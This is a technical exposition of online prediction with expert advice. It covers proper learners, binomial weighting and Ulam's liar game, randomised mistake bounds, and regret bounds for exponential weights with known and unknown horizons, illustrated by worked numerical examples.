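Each round eliminates one surviving expert, so the losses add up to at least $\frac1N+\dots+\frac12$. For large $N$, a proper learner thus loses about $\ln 4\approx1.39$ times as much as the best learner that may blend the experts' predictions.

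The gap can be much wider for a hypothesis class. A deterministic proper learner must announce one hypothesis before it sees the point, so it is in the same position as Angluin's learner when that learner may propose only candidates. On the class of all single-point functions on the natural numbers, the adversary can therefore force a mistake in all $T$ rounds, although $d=1$.

Randomising removes most of this loss. Chase and Mehalel proved in September 2026 that for every class, some randomised proper learner has expected loss of order at most $d\log T$. The best earlier bound, which Constantinos Daskalakis and Noah Golowich published in 2022, was of order $d\log^6 T$.

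Their learner tries to imitate the Standard Optimal Algorithm, whose predictions need not match any single hypothesis. Let $V$ be a set of hypotheses that may contain the true one. In the good case, there are probabilities on $V$ such that, at every point, a hypothesis drawn with these probabilities disagrees with the Standard Optimal Algorithm with probability at most $2/T$. Over $T$ rounds, predicting with such draws adds at most 2 expected mistakes to the at most $d$ mistakes of the algorithm itself.

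If no such probabilities exist, the minimax theorem and a sampling argument give a list of $T^3$ points such that every hypothesis in $V$ disagrees with the Standard Optimal Algorithm on at least one of them. The hypotheses that disagree at a given point form a set of smaller Littlestone dimension, because the algorithm always predicts the label with the larger dimension. The learner can guess a point on the list where the true hypothesis disagrees and continue with the corresponding set.

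The dimension falls with each guess, so the learner needs at most $d$ guesses, and there are at most $T^{3d}$ ways to make them. Chase and Mehalel treat each way as an expert. One of these experts guesses correctly and loses at most $d+2$. The learner draws among the experts at random, using weights set by the Hedge algorithm, which adds a loss of order $\log T^{3d}=3d\log T$.

The factor $\log T$ is necessary for some classes but not all. For the class of all functions on $d$ points, for example, even a deterministic proper learner makes at most $d$ mistakes, because every function it might announce is in the class. The lower bound again uses single-point functions, this time $N=T/\log T$ of them. The adversary labels every point 0 for as long as the sequence stays realizable.

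- One always draws uniformly from all $N$ functions, including those it has already ruled out. This makes sense because $h_j$ predicts 0 everywhere except at $j$. The learner loses $1/N$ per round, or $T/N=\log T$ in total.
- The other draws uniformly from the survivors. It loses $H_N-1$ if the adversary presents the points one after another, and this is also of order $\log T$.

Mixing the two doesn't help either. In each round, the learner puts at least half of its probability either on functions it has ruled out or on the survivors. If that half is on the ruled-out functions, the adversary repeats the old point that the learner is most likely to label 1, and the learner loses at least $1/(2N)$. If it is on the $g$ survivors, the adversary presents the point of the most likely survivor, the learner loses at least $1/(2g)$, and that survivor is ruled out. Either the survivors run out and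 the learner loses at least $\tfrac12(H_N-1)$ in total, or the adversary repeats an old point in more than $T-N$ rounds and the learner loses at least $(T-N)/(2N)$.

With a million rounds and natural logarithms, $N$ is about 72,000. The uniform learner loses 13.8 and the random survivor loses 10.8. By the argument, an adversary can force every proper learner to lose at least 5.3. A learner that may predict 0 everywhere makes at most one mistake.

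The size of the class has to suit the length of the game. With far more than $T$ functions, a uniform draw almost never hits the point the adversary presents, so a proper learner loses only slightly more than 1. With only a few functions, $H_N-1$ is small. To make one class that is hard for every horizon, Chase and Mehalel combine classes of all sizes and add a marker point for each size, which raises the Littlestone dimension from 1 to 2. For larger $d$, they replace the single-point functions with functions that are 1 at exactly $d$ points and obtain a lower bound of order $d\log T$ whenever $T\ge d^2$.

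## When the best expert makes at most k mistakes

Weighted Majority requires no assumptions about the experts, but a learner can do better if it knows before the first round that some expert will make at most $k$ mistakes, even without knowing which expert or in which rounds. When $k=0$, this is the setting of the halving algorithm. For larger $k$, the learner can delete an expert only after $k+1$ errors, and until then it has to decide how much weight to give experts with different numbers of errors. In *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1996) choose these weights with a rule they call binomial weighting.

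### Binomial weights

The rule replaces each imperfect expert with many copies, one of which is perfect, and then runs halving on the copies. A copy follows its expert except on a few chosen rounds, where it predicts the opposite. If an expert errs only on rounds 4 and 9, the copy that flips exactly those two predictions is always right.

In a long game this would take far too many copies. The learner therefore uses the lazy version of halving, which deletes experts only after the learner's own mistakes, so that flips matter only in those rounds. Write

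$$\binom{q}{\le k}=\binom q0+\binom q1+\dots+\binom qk$$

for the number of ways to choose at most $k$ out of $q$ rounds, and let $D(N,k)$ be the largest $q$ for which

$$N\binom{q}{\le k}\ge 2^q .$$

The learner makes at most $D=D(N,k)$ mistakes. Each expert gets one copy for every choice of at most $k$ of the learner's first $D+1$ mistakes, and that copy flips the expert's predictions in the chosen rounds. By the definition of $D$, there are fewer than $2^{D+1}$ copies at the start. Each mistake deletes at least half of the remaining copies, so none would be left after $D+1$ mistakes. But the copy of the best expert that flips exactly the rounds in which the expert and the learner both err always survives, so the learner cannot make $D+1$ mistakes.

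The learner doesn't have to list the copies. If the learner has made $m$ mistakes, $s=D+1-m$ of the rounds that count are left. An expert with $r$ errors left then has $\binom{s}{\le r}$ surviving copies. In the current round, $\binom{s-1}{\le r}$ of them follow the expert and $\binom{s-1}{\le r-1}$ predict the opposite. The difference is $\binom{s-1}{r}$, so the procedure is a weighted vote in which the expert has weight $\binom{s-1}{r}$.

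For 1,024 experts and $k=3$, $D$ is 20, and the weights change as follows.

| Learner's mistakes so far | 3 errors left | 2 left | 1 left | 0 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 969 | 171 | 19 | 1 |
| 10 | 120 | 45 | 10 | 1 |
| 15 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

Early on, a first error cuts an expert's weight to less than a fifth. After 15 mistakes by the learner, a first error no longer reduces the expert's weight. Weighted Majority multiplies by the same $\beta$ throughout. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues compare the changing factor to a learning rate that decreases as the learner gains knowledge.

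The copies have to cover $D+1$ rounds, although the learner never makes that many mistakes. The report version of the paper (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1994) illustrates this with a single expert who may err once, where $D=1$. Covering only one round gives two copies, which always disagree. The learner might break the tie against the expert and be wrong, then err again when the expert makes its one mistake. Covering two rounds gives three copies, two of which follow the expert at first, so the learner follows it too and makes one mistake.

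A refined version also counts an expert's errors in rounds that the learner predicts correctly, and recomputes $D$ before each round. The worst-case number of mistakes is the same, but on many sequences the refined learner makes fewer.

### Comparison with Weighted Majority

For 1,024 experts and $k=3$, with $q=20$ there are $1{,}024\times1{,}351=1{,}383{,}424$ copies, more than $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$. With $q=21$ there are 1,599,488, fewer than $2^{21}$. So the binomial weights algorithm makes at most 20 mistakes. The Weighted Majority bound is 31.3 at $\beta=1/2$ and 22.8 at the best value, $\beta\approx0.15$. The next table rounds these bounds down, since the number of mistakes is a whole number.

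| $k$ | An adversary can force | Binomial weights | Weighted Majority, best $\beta$ | Weighted Majority, $\beta=1/2$ | Iterated halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 24 | 10 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 15 | 26 | 21 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 22 | 31 | 43 |
| 10 | 32 | 40 | 44 | 48 | 120 |

$D$ is never above the Weighted Majority bound, whatever the $\beta$. By the binomial theorem,

$$(1+\beta)^q=\sum_{i=0}^{q}\binom qi\beta^i\;\ge\;\beta^k\binom{q}{\le k},$$

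because $\beta^i\ge\beta^k$ for $i\le k$. Putting this into the definition of $D$ gives $2^D\le N(1+\beta)^D/\beta^k$, and solving for $D$ gives exactly the bound from the weighted vote. Exponential weights thus approximate the count of copies from above. The difference can be as large as we like, but only slowly. For suitable $N$ it is at least $\tfrac12(\log_2(3k)-1)$.

With few experts, both formulas give bounds that are too high. For three experts and $k=2$, $D=6$, but the learner can guarantee at most 5 mistakes. The optimum for three experts and any $k$ is $2k+1$, and Weighted Majority attains it for any $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1/2. The bound for Weighted Majority, even with the best $\beta$, is larger than this by order $\sqrt k$.

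### Ulam's game

A guessing game introduced by Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam shows how well $D$ measures the prediction game itself. One player thinks of a number from 1 to $N$, and the other tries to find it with yes-or-no questions. The answerer may lie up to $k$ times. Each answer counts as a lie against every number it contradicts, and a number with more than $k$ lies against it is ruled out. Elwyn Berlekamp studied the same problem in terms of sending messages over a noisy channel, and he already gave a number with $r$ lies left and $q$ questions to go the weight $\binom{q}{\le r}$.

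In the prediction game, the experts correspond to the numbers in Ulam's game and their errors to the lies. The adversary divides the experts into those who say 0 and those who say 1, which corresponds to asking a question. The learner predicts, the adversary contradicts it, and each expert who agreed with the learner gets an error. But Ulam's questioner wants to eliminate all numbers but one quickly, while the adversary wants to keep at least one expert in the game as long as it can. Ellis, Ponomarenko and Yan (2004), in *The Rényi-Ulam Pathological Liar Game with a Fixed Number of Lies*, study a version of Ulam's game with the adversary's aim, in which the answerer lies to eliminate every number.

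The same weights give bounds for both games. Suppose there are a million numbers and the answerer may lie once. With $q$ questions left, each number weighs $q+1$ at the start. With 24 questions the total is 25 million, which is more than $2^{24}$, so an answerer who always gives the answer that leaves more weight will have at least two numbers left at the end. The questioner therefore needs at least 25 questions. In the prediction game with a million experts and $k=1$, the learner predicts so that a mistake leaves the smaller total weight. The adversary can force 24 mistakes, but it cannot force 25, because the starting total for 25 mistakes is 26 million, which is less than $2^{25}$.

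To force $D$ mistakes, the adversary must split the weight almost evenly in every round. It can do this with 1,024 experts and $k=3$. In each of the first ten rounds, it splits every group of experts with equal records in half. Whatever the learner does, after these rounds one expert has no errors, 10 have one, 45 have two, 120 have three, and the other 848 have more than three. With ten rounds to go, the remaining 176 experts have a total weight of 1,351, above the $2^{10}=1{,}024$ needed to force ten more mistakes. The adversary can keep the splits even enough to force those ten, so the optimal mistake bound is exactly 20.

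Experts who can make no further mistakes each have weight 1, so the adversary can use them to even out the two sides more easily. Joel Spencer used this idea in 1992 to build a strategy for Ulam's questioner, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues turn it into a strategy for the adversary. They prove that for every $k$ there is a number $N_k$ such that, with more than $N_k$ experts, $D$ exceeds the optimum by at most 1, and for most $N$ it equals the optimum. Their $N_k$ is of order $2^{2^k}$, which is about 4 billion for $k=5$ and far beyond any practical number of experts for $k=10$.

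The optimum can be one less than $D$. Ellis and colleagues solve the case $k=1$ exactly, and by their formula the optimum is always $D$ when $N$ is even. With 29 experts, $D=8$ because $29\times9=261\ge256$. But 29 is odd, so the adversary's best first split is 15 against 14. If the group of 15 errs, the experts' total weight is then $14\times8+15=127$, one short of the 128 the adversary needs to force seven more mistakes. The learner can therefore keep its mistakes to 7, whereas with 30 experts the adversary can force 8.

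An adversary can also do well with advice fixed in advance, if the experts' predictions over $q$ rounds form a covering code. This is a set of $q$-bit words such that every $q$-bit word differs from at least one of them in at most $k$ places. The best-known example is the Hamming code, which has 16 words of length 7, and each of the 128 possible words differs from one of them in at most one place. If each of 16 experts predicts a different word of this code, the adversary can make any deterministic learner err in all seven rounds while some expert errs at most once, and $D(16,1)$ is also 7.

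Such perfect codes are rare, but random ones are nearly as good. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues choose words at random, add every word that these leave uncovered, and find that $N$ words suffice whenever

$$N\ge\frac{2^q}{\binom{q}{\le k}}\left(1+\ln\binom{q}{\le k}\right).$$

The extra factor reduces the number of mistakes the adversary can force by only a logarithmic amount, and the 32 in the table comes from this formula. The ratio of $D$ to the optimum therefore tends to 1 as $N$ or $k$ grows. An adversary who adapts the advice can come closer to $D$. If $k$ is a fixed fraction, below one half, of the number $q$ of forced mistakes, *Linearly bounded liars, adaptive covering codes, and deterministic random walks* (Cooper and Ellis, 2009) reduces the extra factor to order $\sqrt{\log\log q}$.

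### Is the randomised optimum half of D?

By the rounding argument, a randomised learner's optimal loss is at least half the deterministic optimum. For exponential weights, randomising exactly halves the deterministic bound. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues tried to reach half of $D$, plus at most a constant, with binomial weights but did not succeed, and the question stayed open for decades. In the blog post *Binomial Weighting*, John Langford calls the remaining factor of 2 "frustrating", because the method otherwise needs so little tuning.

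The difficulty is that the number of copies says how many mistakes a deterministic learner can still make but does not directly give a probability. In their 1997 paper, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use exponential weights instead and bound the expected loss by

$$k+\sqrt{k\ln N}+\tfrac12\log_2N .$$

This is close to half the deterministic optimum when $k$ is much smaller or much larger than $\log N$, but not in between. For 1,024 experts and $k=3$, it gives 12.6. The deterministic optimum is 20, so no learner can guarantee less than 10.

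*Continuous Experts and the Binning Algorithm* (Abernethy, Langford and Warmuth, 2006) gives a randomised counterpart of binomial weights. It relaxes the game by letting the adversary send any fraction of an expert to either side, which removes uneven splits such as 15 against 14. The algorithm is optimal for this relaxed game. For ordinary experts, the paper shows that a mistake bound of half the deterministic optimum, plus a constant, is achievable if $N$ is large enough for the given $k$. A post announcing the work, *Exact Online Learning for Classification*, adds that the learner must still know $k$ and that a practical algorithm would have to work without it.

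Brânzei and Peres gave explicit bounds for the case where $k$ is small compared with $\log N$. For $1\le k<\tfrac12\ln N$ the optimal loss is at most

$$\left(1+\frac{2k}{\ln N}\right)\left(\log_4N+k\log_4\frac{\log_2N}{k}\right),$$

and they have a lower bound that differs from this by an amount of order $k$. With $2^{100}$ experts and $k=3$, the optimum lies between 57 and 62.6, while the 1997 formula gives 67.4. $D$ is 118 here, and half of it is 59. These bounds also hold when the outcome can take more than two values.

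### Two experts

For two experts, $D=2k+1$, which is also the deterministic optimum. The randomised optimum is larger than $D/2=k+\tfrac12$.

Let one expert always say 0 and the other always say 1, and let the adversary toss a fair coin for every outcome. Every learner's expected loss is 1/2 per round, so its expected total loss is half the expected length of the game. The adversary can go on as long as some expert will still have at most $k$ errors whichever outcome comes next. It therefore stops as soon as both outcomes have come up at least $k$ times and one of them more than $k$ times.

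Let $p=\binom{2k}{k}/4^k$, the probability that $2k$ tosses split evenly. After $2k$ tosses the rarer outcome is short of $k$ by some number, whose average is $kp$. Each missing occurrence takes two more tosses on average, which adds $2kp$ rounds. If the tosses split evenly, one more round is needed, which adds $p$. The expected length is therefore $2k+2kp+p$, and half of this is

$$k+\left(k+\tfrac12\right)\frac{\binom{2k}{k}}{4^k}.$$

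Filmus and colleagues prove that this is exactly the optimal loss, because rounds in which the two experts agree never help the adversary.

| $k$ | Deterministic optimum | Half of it | Randomised optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 21 | 10.5 | 11.85 |
| 100 | 201 | 100.5 | 105.66 |

The excess over half grows like $\sqrt{k/\pi}$, so no constant can cover it, and the answer to the 1996 question is no.

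With two experts and $k=1$, the optimal learner predicts each outcome with probability 1/2 at the first disagreement. One expert then has one mistake, and at the second disagreement the learner sides with the expert with no mistakes with probability 3/4. If that expert is right, the other has made two mistakes and is ruled out. The learner follows the remaining expert from then on and loses at most 1 more, so its total is at most $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+1=1.75$. If that expert is wrong, both have one mistake, and neither can make another without being ruled out. The learner loses 1/2 at the third disagreement and nothing afterwards, so its total is again $\tfrac12+\tfrac34+\tfrac12=1.75$.

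### The answer for every N and k

Two experts are also the worst case in terms of order. Filmus and colleagues showed in 2023 that for all $N\ge2$ and all $k$ the randomised optimum is at most

$$\frac{D(N,k)}2+O\!\left(\sqrt{D(N,k)}\right).$$

Their learner uses the balancing rule from the case $k=0$, but the trees that describe the adversary's strategies may now contain any branch on which some expert makes at most $k$ errors. As before, the optimal expected number of mistakes for a randomised learner is half the largest average branch length of any such tree.

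They bound the average length by noting that a random sequence of $t$ outcomes fits one of the $N$ experts up to $k$ errors with probability at most $N\binom{t}{\le k}/2^t$. This probability falls towards 0 once $t$ exceeds $D$ by several times $\sqrt D$. Nearly all branches of the adversary's best tree have close to the average length. If the average were much larger than $D+\sqrt D$, most random sequences of that length would therefore lie inside the tree and fit an expert up to $k$ errors, contradicting the probability bound.

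Randomising therefore halves the optimal loss, up to lower-order terms, for every $N$ and $k$. Filmus and colleagues note that Vovk's 1990 results already imply this, and their new result is the size of the lower-order terms. When the best expert makes $\log_2N$ mistakes, which is between small and large $k$, $D$ is about $4.40\log_2N$ for large $N$. The optimal randomised loss is then about $2.20\log_2N$, compared with $2.33\log_2N$ from the 1997 formula.

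In terms of order, the optimal loss is

$$k+\Theta\!\left(\sqrt{k\log N}+\log N\right),$$

so the regret is of order $\sqrt{k\log N}+\log N$. When $k$ is below $\log N$, most of this is the cost of finding a good expert at all. When $k$ is larger, the square root dominates, but it shrinks relative to $k$. With 1,024 experts and $k=10{,}000$, the 1997 formula gives a loss of at most 10,268, while an adversary can make any deterministic learner err 20,010 times. For a hypothesis class, the Littlestone dimension takes the place of $\log N$.

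In a game with no more rounds than the optimal loss, the learner can do no better than predict 1/2 every time.

### When the learner does not know k

Binomial weights and the balancing rule both need $k$ as an input. If the guess for $k$ is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the learner is too lenient with bad experts. Langford suggests spreading a prior weight over the possible values of $k$, as the weighted version of halving spreads one over experts.

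Another remedy is to guess and double. The learner starts with a small guess for $k$, tunes its weights to that guess, and restarts with a larger one once every expert has made more mistakes than the guess. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1997) show that this raises the regret bound only by a small constant factor. But each restart discards what the learner knows about the experts. Yaroshinsky, El-Yaniv and Seiden (2004), in *How to Better Use Expert Advice*, avoid restarts and bring the constant in front of $\sqrt{k\ln N}$ close to $\sqrt2$, compared with 1 for a learner that knows $k$.

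Filmus and colleagues run the optimal learners for $k=0,1,2,\dots$ side by side and treat them as experts. They give learner $k$ a starting weight of $1/((k+1)(k+2))$ and combine the predictions with Squint, an algorithm by Wouter Koolen and Tim van Erven. If the optimal loss for the true $k$ is $M$, the combined learner has loss at most $M+O(\sqrt{M\log M})$.

The better method depends on how $k$ compares with $\log N$. For a fixed pool and growing $k$, the regret is of order $\sqrt k$ and the extra term is of order $\sqrt{k\log k}$, so a constant factor on the regret adds less loss. If $k$ is small compared with $\log N$, most of the loss is the $\tfrac12\log_2N$ for finding the good expert. The combined learner is then better because it keeps the leading constant on that term, which the other method multiplies by a constant factor. Filmus and colleagues leave open how small the extra loss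 can be.

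## Regret over T rounds against N experts

If the best expert errs in a fixed share of the rounds, its mistakes make up most of any good learner's loss. For example, a best expert that is wrong 40% of the time makes $k=0.4\,T$ mistakes, and a learner that loses $0.41\,T$ is doing nearly as well as possible. The learner can influence only its regret, which is its loss in excess of $k$. When $k$ is known, the optimal regret is of order $\sqrt{k\log N}+\log N$. So if $k$ grows in proportion to $T$, the regret grows like $\sqrt{T\log N}$, and the regret per round shrinks towards zero. A guarantee that depends only on $T$ and $N$ is useful because the length of the game is often known before the quality of the experts.

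### Exponential weights

Let $L_{t,i}$ be the number of mistakes that expert $i$ makes in the first $t$ rounds. In round $t$ the exponential weights algorithm gives expert $i$ the weight $e^{-\eta L_{t-1,i}}$, where the learning rate $\eta$ is a positive number. The learner predicts 1 with a probability equal to the weighted share of the experts who predict 1:

$$p_t=\frac{\sum_i e^{-\eta L_{t-1,i}}\,x_{t,i}}{\sum_i e^{-\eta L_{t-1,i}}} .$$

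These are the weights of Weighted Majority with $\beta=e^{-\eta}$, but the learner no longer always predicts with the heavier group. Predicting this way is the same as drawing an expert with probability proportional to its weight and copying its prediction, so the learner is proper. The algorithm is also called randomised weighted majority or Hedge.

In the five-round example with experts A, B and C, the formula below gives a best learning rate of about 1.33, so each mistake cuts an expert's weight to 27% of its previous value. The learner's total loss is 2.31 and its regret is 1.31, compared with a regret of 1.67 for the averaging learner and 1.5 for always predicting 1/2.

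To bound the regret on any sequence, we again track the total weight $W_t$ after round $t$, starting from $W_0=N$. Let $a_t=|p_t-y_t|$ be the learner's loss. This is exactly the share of the weight on the experts who are wrong in round $t$, so

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\bigl(1-a_t+a_te^{-\eta}\bigr).$$

Write $f(\eta)=\ln(1-a+ae^{-\eta})$. Then $f(0)=0$ and $f'(0)=-a$. The second derivative is $b(1-b)$, where $b$ is the share of the weight that the wrong experts hold after the update, and $b(1-b)$ is never more than 1/4. Hence $f(\eta)\le-\eta a+\eta^2/8$. Adding this up over all rounds gives

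$$\ln W_T\le\ln N-\eta\sum_{t=1}^Ta_t+\frac{\eta^2T}{8}.$$

The best expert's weight $e^{-\eta k}$ is part of $W_T$, so $\ln W_T\ge-\eta k$. Combining the two and dividing by $\eta$ bounds the regret:

$$R_T\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is the cost of starting with equal weights, and it is large if the learner is slow to shift weight to the good experts. The second is the cost of reacting to every round, including those in which a good expert was merely unlucky. The two terms are equal at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, which gives

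$$R_T\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

The proof also works when the experts' losses are fractions between 0 and 1. Because the exponential function is convex, $e^{-\eta\ell}\le1-\ell+\ell e^{-\eta}$ for any loss $\ell$ in this range. The equation for $W_t$ then becomes an upper bound, which is all the proof needs.

For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is 186, or 1.9% of the rounds. The best learning rate is about 0.074, so each mistake reduces an expert's weight by 7%, and an expert 10 mistakes behind the leader has about half the leader's weight. If the best expert is wrong in 40% of the rounds, this learner's loss is at most 4,186. The corresponding guarantee for the deterministic vote with $\beta=0.6$ is 9,187, and always predicting 1/2 gives a loss of 5,000.

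The bound grows slowly with the number of experts, reaching 263 for a million of them. With 100 times as many rounds, it grows tenfold, so the bound on regret per round falls by a factor of 10. Setting the learning rate $\eta$ to half or twice its best value raises the bound by only a quarter, to 232.

The factor 1/8 requires the exact second derivative. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) first prove a simpler version with $\eta T/2$ in place of $\eta T/8$, which doubles the final bound to 372 in the example. They leave the sharper analysis as an exercise.

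### Experts who toss coins

No learner can do much better when there are many experts. Suppose the adversary tosses a fair coin for every outcome and another for every prediction by every expert. Any learner then loses 1/2 per round on average, or $T/2$ in total. Each expert also loses $T/2$ on average, but after $T$ rounds the best of the $N$ experts will, by chance, have lost well below $T/2$.

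Whether a given expert is wrong in a given round is itself a fair coin toss, independent of all the others. An expert's number of mistakes therefore has mean $T/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt T/2$. Let $Z_i$ be the number of standard deviations by which expert $i$ ends up below $T/2$. The expected regret of any learner is

$$\frac{\sqrt T}{2}\;\mathbb E\max_{1\le i\le N}Z_i .$$

For fixed $N$, as $T$ grows, the $Z_i$ converge in distribution to independent standard normal variables by the central limit theorem, and their expected maximum converges to that of the normal variables.

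The remaining step is to show that the largest of $N$ normal variables is about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Take any small $\delta>0$ and set $b=\sqrt{2(1-\delta)\ln N}$. A standard normal variable exceeds $b$ with a probability of order $N^{-(1-\delta)}/b$. Among $N$ variables, the expected number above $b$ is therefore of order $N^{\delta}/b$, which tends to infinity. Since the variables are independent, the probability that none of them exceeds $b$ tends to 0. The maximum is negative only with probability $2^{-N}$, so such cases hardly affect the average. The expected maximum is thus at least $(1-o(1))\,b$, and because $\delta$ can be as small as we like, the adversary forces a regret of at least

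$$(1-o(1))\,\frac{\sqrt T}{2}\,\sqrt{2\ln N}\;=\;(1-o(1))\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}} .$$

This has the same constant as the upper bound, but the two approach each other slowly. The table shows both for $T=10{,}000$.

| Experts | Regret that coin-tossing experts force | Bound for exponential weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77 | 107 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 125 | 152 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 162 | 186 | 0.87 |
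| 1,000,000 | 243 | 263 | 0.93 |

So for 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds the minimax regret lies between 162 and 186.

In 1997 Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues stated the result as

$$V_{N,T}=(1+o(1))\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}\qquad\text{as }N,T\to\infty .$$

Here $T$ has to grow much faster than $\ln N$. If there are $2^T$ experts, one for each possible sequence of outcomes, then one of them is perfect and the minimax regret is exactly $T/2$, whereas the formula would give $0.59\,T$. For a fixed number of experts, the constant multiplying $\sqrt{T}$ stays below $\sqrt{\ln N/2}$ however large $T$ is. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) reports that an adversary can push the regret of exponential weights arbitrarily close to its bound for any fixed $N$ as $T$ grows. A tighter proof for that algorithm therefore can't close the gap, and a learner that does better with few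 experts needs a different rule.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also show why coin tosses are the right kind of adversary. They prove that the minimax value is exactly

$$V_{N,T}=\frac T2-v,$$

where $v$ is the smallest expected loss of the best expert that an adversary can arrange while tossing a fair coin for every outcome. The fair coin makes every learner lose $T/2$, so the adversary has to plan only the advice. Independent random advice is a simple plan and nearly optimal for large $N$. A slightly better one divides the pool into two equal random halves in each round, so that the experts never lean the same way. For even $N$ this raises the expected maximum by a factor of $\sqrt{N/(N-1)}$, which is 5% for 10 experts and 0.05% for 1,000.

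### When the best expert makes few mistakes

The bound of 186 is the same whether the best expert makes 4,000 mistakes or none. The proof adds $\eta^2/8$ for every round, although the second derivative $b(1-b)$ is close to 0 whenever nearly all the weight is on experts who are right. This happens in most rounds when the best expert makes few mistakes.

A bound that takes this into account starts from the same equation for $W_t$, now written with $\beta=e^{-\eta}$. Since $\ln(1-z)\le-z$,

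$$\ln\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}=\ln\bigl(1-(1-\beta)a_t\bigr)\le-(1-\beta)a_t .$$

A round in which the learner loses nothing now costs nothing in the proof. Let $L=\sum_t a_t$ be the learner's total loss. Adding up the rounds and using $W_T\ge\beta^k$ gives

$$L\le\frac{k\ln(1/\beta)+\ln N}{1-\beta}.$$

The numerator is the same as in the deterministic bound, but the denominator is larger. With $\beta=1/2$ the factor on $k$ is 1.39 instead of 2.41, and it tends to 1 as $\beta$ approaches 1.

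To choose $\beta$, we can use the inequality $\ln(1/\beta)\le(1-\beta^2)/(2\beta)$, which turns the bound into

$$L\le k\,\frac{1+\beta}{2\beta}+\frac{\ln N}{1-\beta}.$$

Setting $\beta=1/(1+s)$ makes the right side equal to $k+ks/2+\ln N+(\ln N)/s$. The two terms with $s$ are equal at $s=\sqrt{2\ln N/k}$, where they add up to $\sqrt{2k\ln N}$. The regret is therefore at most

$$R_T\;\le\;\sqrt{2k\ln N}+\ln N .$$

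At $k=0$ the formula for $s$ gives infinity and $\beta=0$, so one mistake removes an expert. The learner then follows a randomly chosen surviving expert, and its bound is $\ln N$. The halving bound is $\log_2 N$ rounded down, and $\log_2 N$ is 1.44 times $\ln N$. For 1,000 experts the two bounds are 6.9 and 9.

The next table compares the bounds for 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds. The last column gives the bound $\sqrt{k\ln N}+\tfrac12\log_2N$, which Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved for a learner that also uses exponential weights but does not simply copy a random expert.

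| Best expert's mistakes $k$ | $\eta$ tuned to $T$ | $\sqrt{2k\ln N}+\ln N$ | $\sqrt{k\ln N}+\tfrac12\log_2N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 186 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 186 | 19 | 13 |
| 100 | 186 | 44 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 186 | 124 | 88 |
| 4,000 | 186 | 242 | 171 |

The middle bound is smaller than the first when the best expert errs in less than about 23% of the rounds. Above that, the first bound, which is tuned to $T$, is smaller.

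For known $T$, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues bound the regret by $\sqrt{T\ln(N+1)/2}+\tfrac12\log_2(N+1)$. This follows from their bound in terms of $k$ if we add an expert who always predicts 1/2. That expert's loss is $T/2$, so the best of the $N+1$ experts loses at most $T/2$, and we can substitute $T/2$ for $k$. In the example, the bound is 191. The difference from 186 is almost entirely the term $\tfrac12\log_2(N+1)$, since one more expert hardly changes the square root.

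All these bounds in terms of $k$ assume that the learner starts with a good value of $k$ for tuning. For a learner without one, *How to Better Use Expert Advice* gives the constant in front of $\sqrt{k\ln N}$ as 3.32 for the guess-and-double method and 2.83 for a 2002 method by Peter Auer and others that avoids restarts.

### When the learner does not know T

The learning rate $\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$ requires the learner to know the horizon $T$, which is often unknown, for example when a forecasting service runs until someone shuts it down. The learner then needs an anytime guarantee, which bounds the regret after every round $t$ by a constant times $\sqrt t$. This is equivalent to letting the adversary decide when the game ends.

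The doubling trick obtains such a guarantee from any algorithm for known horizons. The learner plays a game of one round, then a new game of two rounds, then one of four, and so on, and forgets everything at each restart. If the algorithm has regret at most $c\sqrt T$ when it knows $T$, its total regret is at most the sum of the regrets in these blocks, because the best expert overall does no better in a block than that block's own best expert. If the game stops during the block of length $2^m$, at least $2^m$ rounds have passed, and so

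$$R_t\le c\sum_{j=0}^m\sqrt{2^j}\;\le\;c\,\frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt2-1}\sqrt{t}\;=\;(2+\sqrt2)\,c\sqrt t .$$

Not knowing the horizon thus multiplies the bound by up to 3.41, from 186 to 635 in the example. Luo and Schapire (2013) lower the factor to about 3 in *Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon*. Their learner plays as if the horizon were random, with the probability of length $t$ proportional to $1/t^{2.35}$, and the bound holds even when an adversary picks the true length.

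Letting the learning rate fall with time does much better. The learner uses a rate $\eta_t$ in round $t$ and computes all the weights afresh from the total losses, as $e^{-\eta_tL_{t-1,i}}$. A mistake from round 1 therefore weighs less and less as the game goes on. To analyse this learner, define

$$\Phi_t(\eta)=-\frac1\eta\ln\Bigl(\frac1N\sum_ie^{-\eta L_{t,i}}\Bigr).$$

It starts at $\Phi_0(\eta)=0$, and it is never more than the best expert's loss so far plus $(\ln N)/\eta$. One round of the earlier proof, rewritten, says that

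$$a_t\le\Phi_t(\eta_t)-\Phi_{t-1}(\eta_t)+\frac{\eta_t}8 .$$

If the rate never changed, these differences would cancel in the sum. When the rate falls, the sum also contains the terms $\Phi_t(\eta_t)-\Phi_t(\eta_{t+1})$. They are never positive, because $\Phi_t(\eta)$ can only grow when $\eta$ shrinks. The changes in rate therefore cost nothing, and

$$R_T\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta_T}+\frac18\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t .$$

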